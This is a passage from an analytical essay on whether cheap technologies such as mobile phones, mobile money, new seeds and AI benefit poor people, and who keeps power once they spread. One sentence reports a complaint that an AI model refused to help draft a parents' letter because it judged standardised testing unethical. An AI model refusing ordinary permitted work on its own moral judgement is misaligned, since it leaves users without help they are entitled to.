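Missed opportunities almost disappeared in each region when phones arrived, and hardly changed in regions that did not yet have them. Fishermen had thrown away 5 to 8 per cent of the daily catch before they had phones, and threw away none afterwards. Their profits rose by about 8 per cent on average, while the price consumers paid fell by 4 per cent. Jensen notes that this saving was tiny compared with a household's total spending.

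Boats with phones earned an extra 184 rupees a day, and boats without them an extra 97. As Toyama would expect, the larger gain went to people who already had more, since the boats with phones were bigger on average. But the others gained too, without buying anything, because boats with phones sailed elsewhere when the local catch was large and left more buyers behind. Counting only the people who own a device can therefore understate how many benefit from it. Fishermen lost some protection against bad days, because a poor catch had often fetched a high price, and this happened less once boats from other places could bring in fish.

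Jensen also considered whether phones had changed prices in some other way, such as by helping buyers collude. He predicted how the new movements of fish would change prices, using only the relationship between supply and price before phones arrived, and his predictions closely matched what happened. Critics have still attacked his methods and cited research that reached different conclusions. His result also depends on fishermen being free to sell to anyone. Those he interviewed said they were, but in some fisheries a man who has borrowed from a buyer must sell to that buyer, so he could not accept a better price he heard about by phone.

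### M-Pesa and Kenyan households

M-Pesa, a Kenyan service launched in 2007, lets people store money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. Kenya had only about 2,700 cash machines, and M-Pesa gave people without a bank account a way to save and to receive money from relatives. Toyama's claim that technology cannot replace missing institutions looks too strong in this case, although M-Pesa needed an institution of its own, a network that grew to about 110,000 agents who take in and pay out cash.

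In 2016, Suri and Jack estimated in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2 per cent of the total, out of extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 per person per day. They had surveyed households repeatedly between 2008 and 2014. They counted how many agents had opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, and checked whether households near many new agents were better off in 2014 than others in the same locality. They did this rather than compare M-Pesa users with non-users because users may be more enterprising to begin with, which would have made that comparison misleading.

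Each extra M-Pesa agent nearby reduced a household's chance of being in extreme poverty by about 0.7 percentage points on average, and by about 1.5 points if a woman headed it. Suri and Jack found that female-headed households near six new agents consumed about 18.5 per cent more per person than those near none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 points lower. The overall rate in the sample was 43.3 per cent. Suri and Jack think that women gained more because they saved more and left farming for business, and they estimate that M-Pesa led 185,000 women to make that move. The larger gain for women does not look like simple amplification, and it remained after Suri and Jack allowed for education, wealth and whether the household had a bank account.

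The evidence for other households is weaker. Average consumption in 2014 was higher near new agents, but Suri and Jack found that it had grown more there since 2008 only among households headed by women. Among those headed by men, growth was if anything slightly lower.

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), object that the study had no control group and so cannot show what would have happened without M-Pesa. This is too harsh, because households that gained few or no agents nearby serve as the comparison. Their better objection is that agents prefer prosperous areas, so prosperity might have attracted the agents rather than resulted from them. Suri and Jack had tried to deal with this problem. They found that the spread of agents up to 2010 was not systematically related to households' earlier circumstances,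 including their food consumption in 2007, and they ignored agents who opened later because those may have chosen their sites more carefully. These checks make the problem less likely but can't rule it out.

Bateman and colleagues also argue that a woman who opens a stall may take customers from her neighbours. Suppose M-Pesa helps one household open a stall that raises its income by $5 a week but costs a neighbour $2 a week. Comparing the two households would suggest a gain of $7, but together they are only $3 better off. Suri and Jack did not measure such losses, so the true number of households lifted out of poverty could be well below 194,000.

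Another objection is that small businesses often fail. Bateman and colleagues cite a Kenyan survey in which almost 46 per cent of small firms closed within a year. This matters less than it might seem, because Suri and Jack measured consumption at least three years after the agents opened, so their averages include families whose stalls had already failed. The exception is families who had dropped out of the survey, and outside Nairobi 35 per cent had. (The survey stopped covering Nairobi after 2011.)

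Bateman and colleagues also blame M-Pesa for debt, since it gives people instant access to loans that some use for gambling. A family that borrows to spend will look better off in a survey until it has to repay. However, Suri and Jack found that savings rose with access to agents. The last objection, which resembles Toyama's argument, is that M-Pesa helps people who have relatives with money to send, and a quicker transfer may bring nothing to those whose relatives are all poor.

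Jack and Suri (2012) responded to an earlier complaint that M-Pesa was leaving the poor behind. They wrote that poor Kenyans had adopted it more slowly than rich ones but were increasingly doing so, and that the data did not show that M-Pesa hurt them.

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lot which villages get the service, so agents can't choose the best places. Batista and Vicente (2023), in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, used this method to study the arrival of mobile money in rural Mozambique. Families received more money from relatives and were better off, especially after floods and other setbacks. More people also left the villages, and those who stayed farmed less. These results support the idea that mobile money can help poor households, though they don't confirm the Kenyan total. They also suggest that part of the benefit comes from making it easier to leave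 a poor place and support the family from elsewhere.

Other countries have found Kenya's success hard to repeat. Suri, Aker and colleagues (2023) review the evidence in *Mobile Money* and conclude that use remains limited in most places. Only 15 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa save through mobile money, for example. A villager with a phone and a mobile money account still needs a nearby agent who can hand over cash. VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023) identifies agents as the weak point in Uganda and argues that they need extra support in poor rural areas.

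### New seeds and the Green Revolution

In the Green Revolution, which began in the 1960s, plant breeders produced varieties of rice, wheat and other crops that gave much larger harvests, and farmers in Asia and Latin America quickly adopted them. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated the effects in 90 developing countries. They first compared the yields of crops for which breeders had released new varieties with those of crops that did not yet have any. Then they used the mix of crops each country had grown beforehand to predict its gain. If new varieties raised rice yields by 50 per cent and cassava yields by 5 per cent, for example, a country whose output was 60 per cent rice and 40 per cent cassava would gain 32 per cent. This prediction does not depend on whether the country later had a good government or a booming economy, so it helps to isolate the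 effect of the seeds.

By this method, the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. If they had come ten years later, average income in 2010 would have been 17 per cent lower, a loss of $1,273 per person. The loss would have been smaller in today's least developed countries, at $392 per person, partly because some of the other countries had grown fairly rich by 2010. The benefits also depended on what people grew. Rice and wheat improved early and by a lot, whereas cassava and sorghum improved later and only modestly.

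Gollin and colleagues found that higher yields also reduced population growth, so the extra food was not simply shared among more people. About a fifth of the gain in income came from a rise in the working-age share of the population.

Public research centres, funded by aid agencies and by foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller, developed most of the early Green Revolution varieties and put them in the public domain, so no company controlled the seeds. Farmers could save seed from their harvests and sell it or give it to neighbours. The breeders also worked on problems that many poor farmers shared, whereas a company would have had reason to concentrate on its most profitable customers. Therefore, although the Green Revolution is strong evidence that a technology can benefit poor countries on a huge scale, it is weak evidence that a technology will do so whoever owns it.

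National averages do not show which farmers gained. *Beer, barley, livestock, milk*, a study of farmers in Rajasthan, India, summarises research in which wealthier farmers with larger farms benefited more, because they could pay for the fertiliser and pesticides that the new seeds needed. Freebairn's *Did the Green Revolution concentrate incomes?* reviewed 25 years of studies, most of which reported that inequality had grown between farms and between regions. One exception was Chaudhry's *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes* (1982), which found that in Pakistan the gaps between small and large farms, and between richer and poorer farming regions, had narrowed.

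Inequality can grow while the poor gain. If a small farmer's income rises from $100 to $130 and a large farmer's from $1,000 to $1,500, the gap widens in both dollars and proportion, but the small farmer is still 30 per cent better off. In the Green Revolution, the poor people who lost were farmers who could not use the new seeds. As the journalist Mantell reported for SciDev.Net, larger harvests pushed down crop prices, and farmers whose yields had not improved received less for the same crop. The lower prices helped landless labourers and poor city dwellers, who buy their food.

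### Trials of AI in poorer countries

The best evidence on AI comes from randomised trials, but most of them used models that are now several generations old. In one of the earliest, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business adviser based on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The final version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did almost 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better.

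The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. Suppose the adviser offers a shopkeeper five reasonable ideas, one of which is to cut prices. An experienced shopkeeper may know that her customers would buy the same amount anyway and ignore the suggestion, while a struggling one may try it and lose money. The missing complement is judgement, which is harder to supply than a phone. Among the AI trials, this is the clearest support for Toyama. It goes further than his usual claim, because weaker entrepreneurs seem to have lost in absolute terms. A better model might ask more about each business before giving advice, but we cannot tell from a trial of GPT-4 whether that would be enough.

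Trials in schools have had better average results. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4, under teachers' guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students outside the programme. A gain of this size would move an average student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 59th from the bottom. Girls and students who started with better marks gained most. Students outside the programme got no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours and the teachers' attention.

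Google DeepMind (2026), Google's AI laboratory, reported a similar result with a newer model in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Eight weeks of teacher-led lessons using Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. Stronger students again benefited most, so the tutor helped students in a poor country on average but may have widened the gaps between them. Google makes the tutor and had an interest in the outcome.

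In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the Kenyan company Penda Health. During some visits, a tool based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o checked the clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. However, their patients were not significantly more likely to say afterwards that they felt better. Many would have recovered anyway, so a benefit to a minority would be hard to detect, but the study does not show that the tool made patients healthier. The tool could also help only people who could reach a clinic with trained staff. OpenAI took part in the study and, like Google, had a stake in the result.

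In both school trials and in Nairobi, a teacher or clinician worked with the AI model, while the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to judge its advice alone. This may help explain why only the entrepreneurs' trial found that weaker users did worse, but the four trials differ in many other ways and are too few for us to be sure. They do suggest that a skilled person can be one of the complements that AI needs. If so, the shortage of skilled people in poor countries is both a reason to want AI there and an obstacle to using it well.

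### Can AI repeat the success of the mobile phone?

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one adult in fifty ever had a landline, but within two decades about half had taken up mobile phones. People call this leapfrogging, because these countries skipped a stage that rich ones went through. Some now hope that AI will let poor countries skip another stage, the slow and expensive training of doctors, teachers and engineers. Sceptics argued in 2026 that it will not, and that poor countries will gain less from it than rich ones.

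Part of their case is that many poor people lack the basic things they need to use AI. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 13 per cent of the region's people have no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60 per cent have coverage but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, the cheapest phone that can go online costs almost a month's income. AI might create enough demand to attract investment in these things, but the sceptics answer that electricity has been useful for 140 years and still has not reached everyone. If a village lacks power, devices and skills, an investor who supplies only one of them will earn little.

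These figures show that most poor Africans will not have their own AI assistant soon, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that AI can help them. In Kerala, fishing crews without phones benefited from other crews having them. Similarly, a teacher can use one working device for a whole class, and a nurse can use one for everyone who comes to the clinic. For this, schools and clinics need electricity and an internet connection. Providing these is a much smaller problem than connecting every household, though still a serious one in rural areas.

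The sceptics also warn that AI systems often work badly far from where their developers trained them. In a South African screening programme, a system for detecting tuberculosis flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays. The developers of an app for skin diseases reported accuracy of about 70 per cent on mostly light-skinned patients, but on dark skin in Uganda its first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis only 17 per cent of the time. Better models and more local data could fix such failures, but the failures show why a clinic needs to test a system on its own patients before relying on it.

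Another argument is that poor economies have less work for AI to improve. AI currently helps most with office work such as programming and analysis. In low-income countries about 57 per cent of workers are in agriculture, compared with 3 per cent in high-income countries, where about three-quarters work in services. This is a good reason to expect AI to raise national income less in poor countries at first. But people can benefit from information even if a computer can do none of their work, as sardine fishermen did when phones raised their profits.

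The sceptics' best argument is that many problems in poor countries have little to do with a lack of knowledge. About 90 per cent of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with about 40 per cent in South Africa, and earlier detection by AI will do little to close that gap where cancer drugs are unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. A midwife can use AI to spot a dangerous pregnancy on an ultrasound scan, but the mother may still need a surgeon, blood and a hospital she can reach in time. Reviews of training programmes for farmers found that farmers often learned and even adopted new methods, but their profits did not reliably rise, in many cases because they had no credit to buy supplies or no market for a larger crop.

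Supporters of AI reply that its advice is worth most where experts are scarce. A patient in London who asks an AI model about a rash could have seen a doctor instead, so the model adds little, but a patient in a village without a doctor does not have that option. Suppose that AI raises the number of correct diagnoses among 1,000 rural patients from 600 to 800, and among 1,000 city patients from 900 to 930. If every city patient can get the right treatment but only 40 per cent of rural ones can, AI leads to 80 more correct treatments in the countryside and 30 more in the city. If only 10 per cent of rural patients can get treatment, the rural gain falls to 20, which is less than the city's.

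The sceptics accept that scarce radiologists could help many more patients with AI. They are right that better health is not the same as economic growth, but a parent whose child recovers from pneumonia is better off whether or not the economy grows. Poor people could still gain even if poor countries gain less than rich ones, and the sceptics do not say that AI will make poor countries poorer in absolute terms. Much of their concern is about who will own AI and collect the income from it.

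## Who holds power after a technology has spread

A person can become better off and lose power at the same time. Power here means the ability to get one's way when someone else wants something different, so it depends on what both sides can do. Suppose a tenant's income rises by half, while new software lets her landlord replace her in an hour instead of a month. She can buy more, but she is in a weaker position to negotiate her rent.

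Sometimes a technology raises both people's incomes and their bargaining power. Phones raised the profits of the Kerala fishermen Jensen studied and let them refuse a low offer, because they could find a better one at another beach. Much of bargaining power consists of having such an alternative. The power a technology's owner has over its users therefore depends on what the owner can do to them and what they could do without the owner.

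### Zuckerberg's lawyers and businesses

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues that ordinary people will gain power if everyone has access to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability. He expects it within a few years and thinks the danger is that a few people, companies or governments will have it to themselves. If everyone has it, he argues, people with competing interests will keep one another in check. Meta plans to offer each person an agent, a program that works on their behalf around the clock, with a free version for billions of people.

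He supports the argument with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he writes, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has far more skill and money than the other. Likewise, if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all others, but if every business had it, the economy would be more dynamic and more people would prosper.

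The lawyer example is most convincing for people who now have no lawyer. In American eviction courts, most landlords have a lawyer and few tenants do. A tenant whose landlord has served an invalid notice may need only basic legal help to win, and AI could supply that cheaply.

Harder cases depend on how AI changes the two sides' relative strength. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal effort, and the landlord puts in 9 units and the tenant 1. She wins one case in ten. If AI adds 10 units to each side, the totals are 19 and 11, and she wins 37 per cent of the time. If AI instead multiplies each side's effort by ten, as Toyama's account of technology as an amplifier would suggest, the totals are 90 and 10, and her chances stay the same. If the landlord pays for ten times as much AI as she gets for free, he gains 100 units and she gains 10. The totals are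 then 109 and 11, and her chances fall to 9 per cent, slightly lower than before either had AI.

Meta's plans make the last case realistic. People who want more than the free version will bid for extra compute, the processing power a model needs to run, in what Zuckerberg calls a dynamic auction. He says it will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But Brandtzaeg (2026) points out in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that auctions follow purchasing power, not need. If a tenant can spare only $20 to save her home and her landlord bids $500 to gain $1,000, the auction would treat his use as 25 times as valuable as hers.

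Zuckerberg could reply that extra compute soon stops helping. A contract contains only so many clauses, and once both lawyers have found every good argument, the judge can decide on the merits. This is plausible for a routine eviction but less so for a long commercial dispute with millions of documents. Cheap lawyers could also increase the number of lawsuits while the number of judges stays the same. A company that used to sue only its largest debtors might then sue all of them, and the debtors would wait in the same queue for a hearing.

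The business example fails for a different reason, which is that equal access to a technology removes only the inequality caused by unequal access. If every bakery in a town gets an equally good adviser, none gains an advantage over the others, and they still compete on location, reputation and access to credit. Customers may benefit from cheaper bread, and a baker who was bad at accounts may catch up, but the bakery with the best site and the most capital keeps both.

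In both thought experiments, Zuckerberg compares a world in which one person has superintelligence with a world in which everyone has it equally. Meta's actual plan falls between these, since everyone would have some, paying customers would have more, and a few companies would own the machines.

### Who controls the system itself

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has advocated decentralised AI for decades, published a reply the same day. According to Shimabukuro, he agreed with Zuckerberg's goal but argued that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. Goertzel compared the arrangement to "home ownership in a company town", because if every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure and under Meta's licences, Meta distributes access but keeps the power.

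In a company town, one firm employed most of the residents and often owned the shop and the houses too. If the firm had sold every family an identical house, the families would have been equal to one another but still dependent on the firm. Goertzel's objection therefore holds even if Zuckerberg is right about the lawyers. Two tenants with equally good agents are evenly matched against each other, but both are at a disadvantage against the company that can change their agents overnight.

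The owners' power over users depends partly on whether users can leave. A mining company had less power over its workers if another mine was hiring nearby, and Meta's users can likewise turn to its rivals. Zuckerberg wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values and can check one another. But switching is harder once an agent has spent years learning someone's habits, and a small rival may have to rent computers from a larger one. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, reports an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Meta trying to catch up. She would apply the rules that American governments have long used for railways and telephone networks, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. If enforced, such rules would limit the owners' power without breaking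 up their companies.

Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker, and he is giving Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. But he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company. He holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are meant to restrain him. Under his plan, the US government would receive unfinished versions of new models before the public did, and he expects the police and armed forces to have more compute than citizens and sometimes better models. There may be good reasons for this, but it gives the state an advantage over individuals, even though Zuckerberg presents wide distribution as a protection against government tyranny.

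### How control survives cheap access

The most direct form of control is to switch the service off. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public, according to the Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*. The company understood that officials feared people could bypass a safeguard and use Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and disagreed that this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, according to the Hindustan Times' *'This is big'*.

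Dewald van Staden, co-founder of the South African start-up Siglia, had 275 software agents building products for clients. On the Sunday after the order, he found that all of them had stopped, he told TechCentral (*The US just showed it can switch off our AI*). The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within the month. India was the second-largest market for Anthropic's consumer service, but Indian users had no more say than anyone else. Anthropic's older models kept working, and it has since released newer ones to the public, so most customers had worse AI for a time rather than none.

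The government with authority over the technology's owner, Anthropic, made the decision over the company's opposition. Andreessen's argument that greed makes owners serve everyone doesn't address this case, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling. In July 2025, Microsoft similarly suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

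Losing a service can leave people worse off than if they had never had it. A clinic that lets its laboratory technician go because a model can read the slides cannot quickly rehire her if it loses access to the model. The better and cheaper the service, the more likely people are to give up their alternatives, so successful diffusion can increase the owner's power.

An owner can also control what a service does without shutting it down. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. A model's provider sets the policy for millions of users at once, whereas a human assistant with the same scruples would inconvenience only one school. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares this to renting from a landlord who can change the terms at any time. By contrast, Komaitis (2026) argues in *How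 AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* that people who disliked a service on the early internet could "fork, and exit", meaning they could copy the software and run their own version.

Other companies set terms as well. An agent that could find the cheapest supplier of everything would strengthen consumers. But according to The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you*, Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights, and JPMorgan Chase says it will keep outside agents out of customers' accounts. Banks have an obvious security reason to block agents, but a shop that blocks them also avoids having its prices compared. Meta has made deals with retailers such as Walmart and Gap so that its agent can shop there. A customer may therefore get a free, very capable agent that can buy only from its maker's partners.

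Hosted access also lets the provider see what people ask. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its assistant, although the company has added an incognito mode. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that in January 2026 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. A poor person may have more to fear from this than a rich one, for example if she asks about an unpaid debt or her immigration status. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which not even Meta could see the conversation. If it works, this would prevent surveillance, but Meta could still withdraw the service or change its price.

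The owner of something scarce can charge far more than it costs to supply. Suppose an hour of AI costs its provider $1 and earns a market trader an extra $10. If several providers compete, she might pay a little over $1 and keep almost $9. A provider without rivals could charge $9.50, and she would still buy it because she would be 50 cents better off. She gains either way, but in the second case nearly all the benefit goes to the provider.

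Overcharging is probably the weakest of these forms of control now, because open-weight models already push AI prices down. It could become stronger if the newest models need computers that few companies can afford. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone's hands* reports that Meta plans to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

### What happens when owners need fewer workers

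Much of ordinary people's power has come from others needing their work. A single worker can threaten to leave, and many together can stop a factory or a port. If AI can do the work, these threats lose their force, even when every worker has AI too.

Suppose an office worker could earn $8 an hour elsewhere, and replacing her would cost her employer $20 an hour. Any wage between the two suits both sides, and if they split the difference she gets $14. If AI can do her job for $10 an hour, the range shrinks to between $8 and $10, and she gets $9. Now suppose AI also makes everything she buys 40 per cent cheaper. Her $9 buys what $15 used to, so she is slightly better off. But her threat to quit is weaker, because her employer would lose only $1 an hour if she left, down from $6.

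Zuckerberg expects AI to create more jobs than it removes if companies build it mainly to strengthen individuals and not to automate office work. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, replies that the AI company's intentions hardly matter. If everyone gets superintelligence, business owners get it too, and they will use it to automate other people's work if they can, so universal access doesn't protect workers from automation.

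Zuckerberg's best counterargument is that compute will always be finite. If an hour of compute can invent something worth $100, nobody should spend that hour replacing a worker who costs $14. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a busy surgeon hires a typist even if the surgeon types faster. It is a good reason to expect some human work to remain, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage, because nobody will pay a typist more than the compute to replace him would cost, and that cost falls as companies build more data centres. The argument also requires compute to stay too scarce to use on office work, which conflicts with the rest of his essay, where everyone has a powerful agent running day and night.

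If wages become a smaller part of people's income, it matters more who owns the machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the US senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed giving the public a share in AI companies. In a Mother Jones interview, *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a research and policy organisation, doubts that this is the right focus. Cavello prefers "public AI", meaning openly available systems that communities can adapt and that governments maintain like other infrastructure. A shareholding could replace some of workers' lost income, but someone with a tiny stake has little influence over the company. Public AI would make people more independent of the companies but would not by itself pay them anything. Both proposals depend on a government that can tax or build, so they would do less for people in poor countries that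 host no large AI company.

### The cotton gin

The cotton gin strengthened the powerful even though its owner lost control of it early on. The American inventor Eli Whitney patented his gin in 1794. It pulled cotton fibre away from the sticky seeds of the variety that grew best across most of the American South. A person could clean about a pound of this cotton a day by hand, and an early gin could clean about fifty. Whitney and his business partner planned to clean the South's cotton themselves and keep two-fifths of it as their fee, rather than sell the machines.

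Planters refused to pay Eli Whitney's high charges for the use of his cotton gin, and the machine was simple enough for local mechanics to copy. The historian Angela Lakwete describes in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) how southern gin makers built and improved their own versions. After years in court, Whitney won an important judgment only when his patent was about to expire, and Congress later refused to renew it. His attempt at a monopoly had failed, and the machine had become cheap and spread across a whole region, much as the diffusion argument predicts.

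American cotton production grew from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to about 2 billion in 1860. Over the same period the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 to almost 4 million. Slaveholders and traders moved roughly a million of them from the older states to new cotton land further south and west, often separating families. The historian Ira Berlin, in *Generations of Captivity* (2003), calls this forced migration the Second Middle Passage, after the voyage that had brought captives from Africa.

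When a technology becomes cheap, the gains tend to go to whoever owns the things that are still scarce. Before the cotton gin, the work of cleaning cotton limited how much could be produced. Afterwards, output depended on land and on people to plant and pick, and planters owned those people. Most of the gains therefore went to planters, giving them more money and a stronger reason to defend slavery. Sven Beckert's *Empire of Cotton* (2014) puts coerced labour and land taken from Native Americans at the centre of the industry's growth.

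The gin was not the only cause. British mill owners wanted far more cotton than they could get, and Lakwete shows that growers had used older kinds of gin long before Whitney. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute much of the later rise in output per worker to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. If Whitney had never lived, someone else would probably have built a similar machine within a few years. But this does little to support the diffusion argument, because that machine would have spread through the same society.

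A better reply for a defender is that enslaved people never had useful access to the gin. They operated the machines, but the law did not let them own property or keep what they earned. The gin is therefore weak evidence about what happens when free people get a cheap tool. Many white farmers without slaves did earn money by growing cotton and taking it to a neighbour's gin, and buyers around the world got cheaper cloth. But the case does disprove the idea that a technology will strengthen the weakest people in a society once its owner loses control of it.

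In *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who has gained from new technology over a thousand years, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that broad gains are never automatic. Wages rise when a technology makes workers more useful to employers, instead of merely replacing them, and when workers have enough power to claim a share. That power depends on institutions such as courts, trade unions and the vote. In Britain, ordinary workers' wages grew much more slowly than output per worker during the first decades of industrialisation. Wages caught up later in the nineteenth century, when new industries needed more people and workers could organise more freely.

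Followers of Schumpeter can point out that wages did eventually rise, and that reformers could win more for workers because there was more to share. Acemoglu and Johnson would agree that technology made these gains possible. But a weaver who lost his trade in 1810 did not live to benefit from them. Acemoglu and Johnson's account is also less useful as a forecast, because better technology can change institutions as well as depend on them. If Orwell was right about muskets, the spread of a technology sometimes gives people the power to claim their share.

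### Whether open weights make people independent

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, that open-weight models free activists from dependence on AI companies. He describes a dissident planning a protest who cannot trust a hosted service, because the company can read her requests and the authorities may demand them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, no company receives her requests. Gladstein adds that hosted services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. His claim is too broad, since many hosted services have free versions, but it does apply to the more powerful paid versions.

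Gladstein reports that his foundation has trained dozens of activists, who have used AI to build apps for prisoners' families and ways to communicate during internet shutdowns. These examples come from an advocate and do not measure who gained power. In *Openness in AI development*, published by the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) presents openness as a way to give people long-term independence and more say over AI.

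A government can download the same open-weight model as a dissident and run it on far more computers. Open weights may therefore give the dissident privacy without making her stronger relative to the police. Privacy can still be decisive if her main danger is discovery, though a local model won't protect her if the police seize her laptop. Gladstein argues that activists have no choice but to use AI, because their governments will use it whatever activists do. If so, having their own model keeps activists from falling further behind, which matters a good deal even if it doesn't let them catch up.

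An essay published by the American Civil Liberties Union of Oklahoma is about whether language models are more like tanks or muskets, to use Orwell's contrast. The answer depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The essay cites an early 2024 survey in which an AI researcher's followers guessed, on average, that an open model would take 16 months to match a new closed one. The Atlantic Council article reports that in mid-July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked fourth in the world on one index of ability. Judged by how quickly others can match them, models now look more like muskets.

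The computers that run open AI models do not spread as easily as the models themselves. New laptops can run models with about 120 billion weights, according to the Atlantic Council, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and needs equipment that few individuals could buy. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the agents activists need. TechCentral found that running AI locally in South Africa was a difficult alternative to using American services, because large American laboratories were buying up the advanced chips. A village clinic could rent a computer to run an open model, but it would then depend on the company that owned the computer. It could at least choose among companies, since any of them can offer the same open model, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can offer Fable.

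Independence also takes skill. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) points out that access to a model does not give people the knowledge to steer it or the ability to replace it. Mozilla, which favours openness, admits that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use. A developer can build a prototype on a hosted model in minutes, but has to assemble many separate parts to build one with open models. Organisations that already have money and expertise can therefore make the most of free open models, much as better-off farmers could with fertiliser in the Green Revolution.

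Since the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, people who leave American services may come to rely on China instead. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* calls this substituting one dependency for another. After the June shutdown, Sridhar Vembu, former head of the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller models, including Chinese open ones. Even rich countries build on Chinese models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, is based on a DeepSeek model, and that Singapore's flagship, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

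Relying on Fable 5 creates a tighter dependency than relying on Qwen, because the US government could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but China cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that is already running in Singapore. Chinese companies can still withhold the next version, and they may also profit from the products and services around the model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares their approach to that of the telecommunications company Huawei, and argues that China gives away the weights, sells the rest of the system and owns the resulting dependency. The supply of new models is also uncertain. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping has called for openness and for security and control in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

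The harm from losing access to the next version of a model depends on what people use the model for. A nurse who checks drug doses with a downloaded model can keep doing so for years, and her patients are no worse off if a hospital abroad has a better one. A small software firm that competes for contracts against users of the newest models may lose its customers within months. A copy that nobody can take away therefore protects people's welfare gains better than it protects their power relative to others.

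## How wide access raises the risk of catastrophic misuse

If nobody can take a downloaded model away from the people who have it, terrorists can keep it as well as nurses. Critics argue that if enough people are able to cause a catastrophe, only one of them has to want to, so their worry doesn't depend on many people being dangerous.

### The arithmetic of a few dangerous people

Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one person refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N. The yearly risk that at least one of them acts is therefore

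1 − (1 − p)^N

If each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a thousand such people create a yearly risk of at least one catastrophe of about 0.1 per cent. A million people, each no more dangerous than the first thousand, create a risk of about 63 per cent. They would cause one catastrophe a year on average, but the risk is below 100 per cent because some years would have none and others two or more.

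The formula counts only the people who could succeed, not everyone who has the tool. If a million people have an AI model that can explain how to make a weapon, but only one in a thousand of them has the practical skill to make it, then N is a thousand and the risk is 0.1 per cent.

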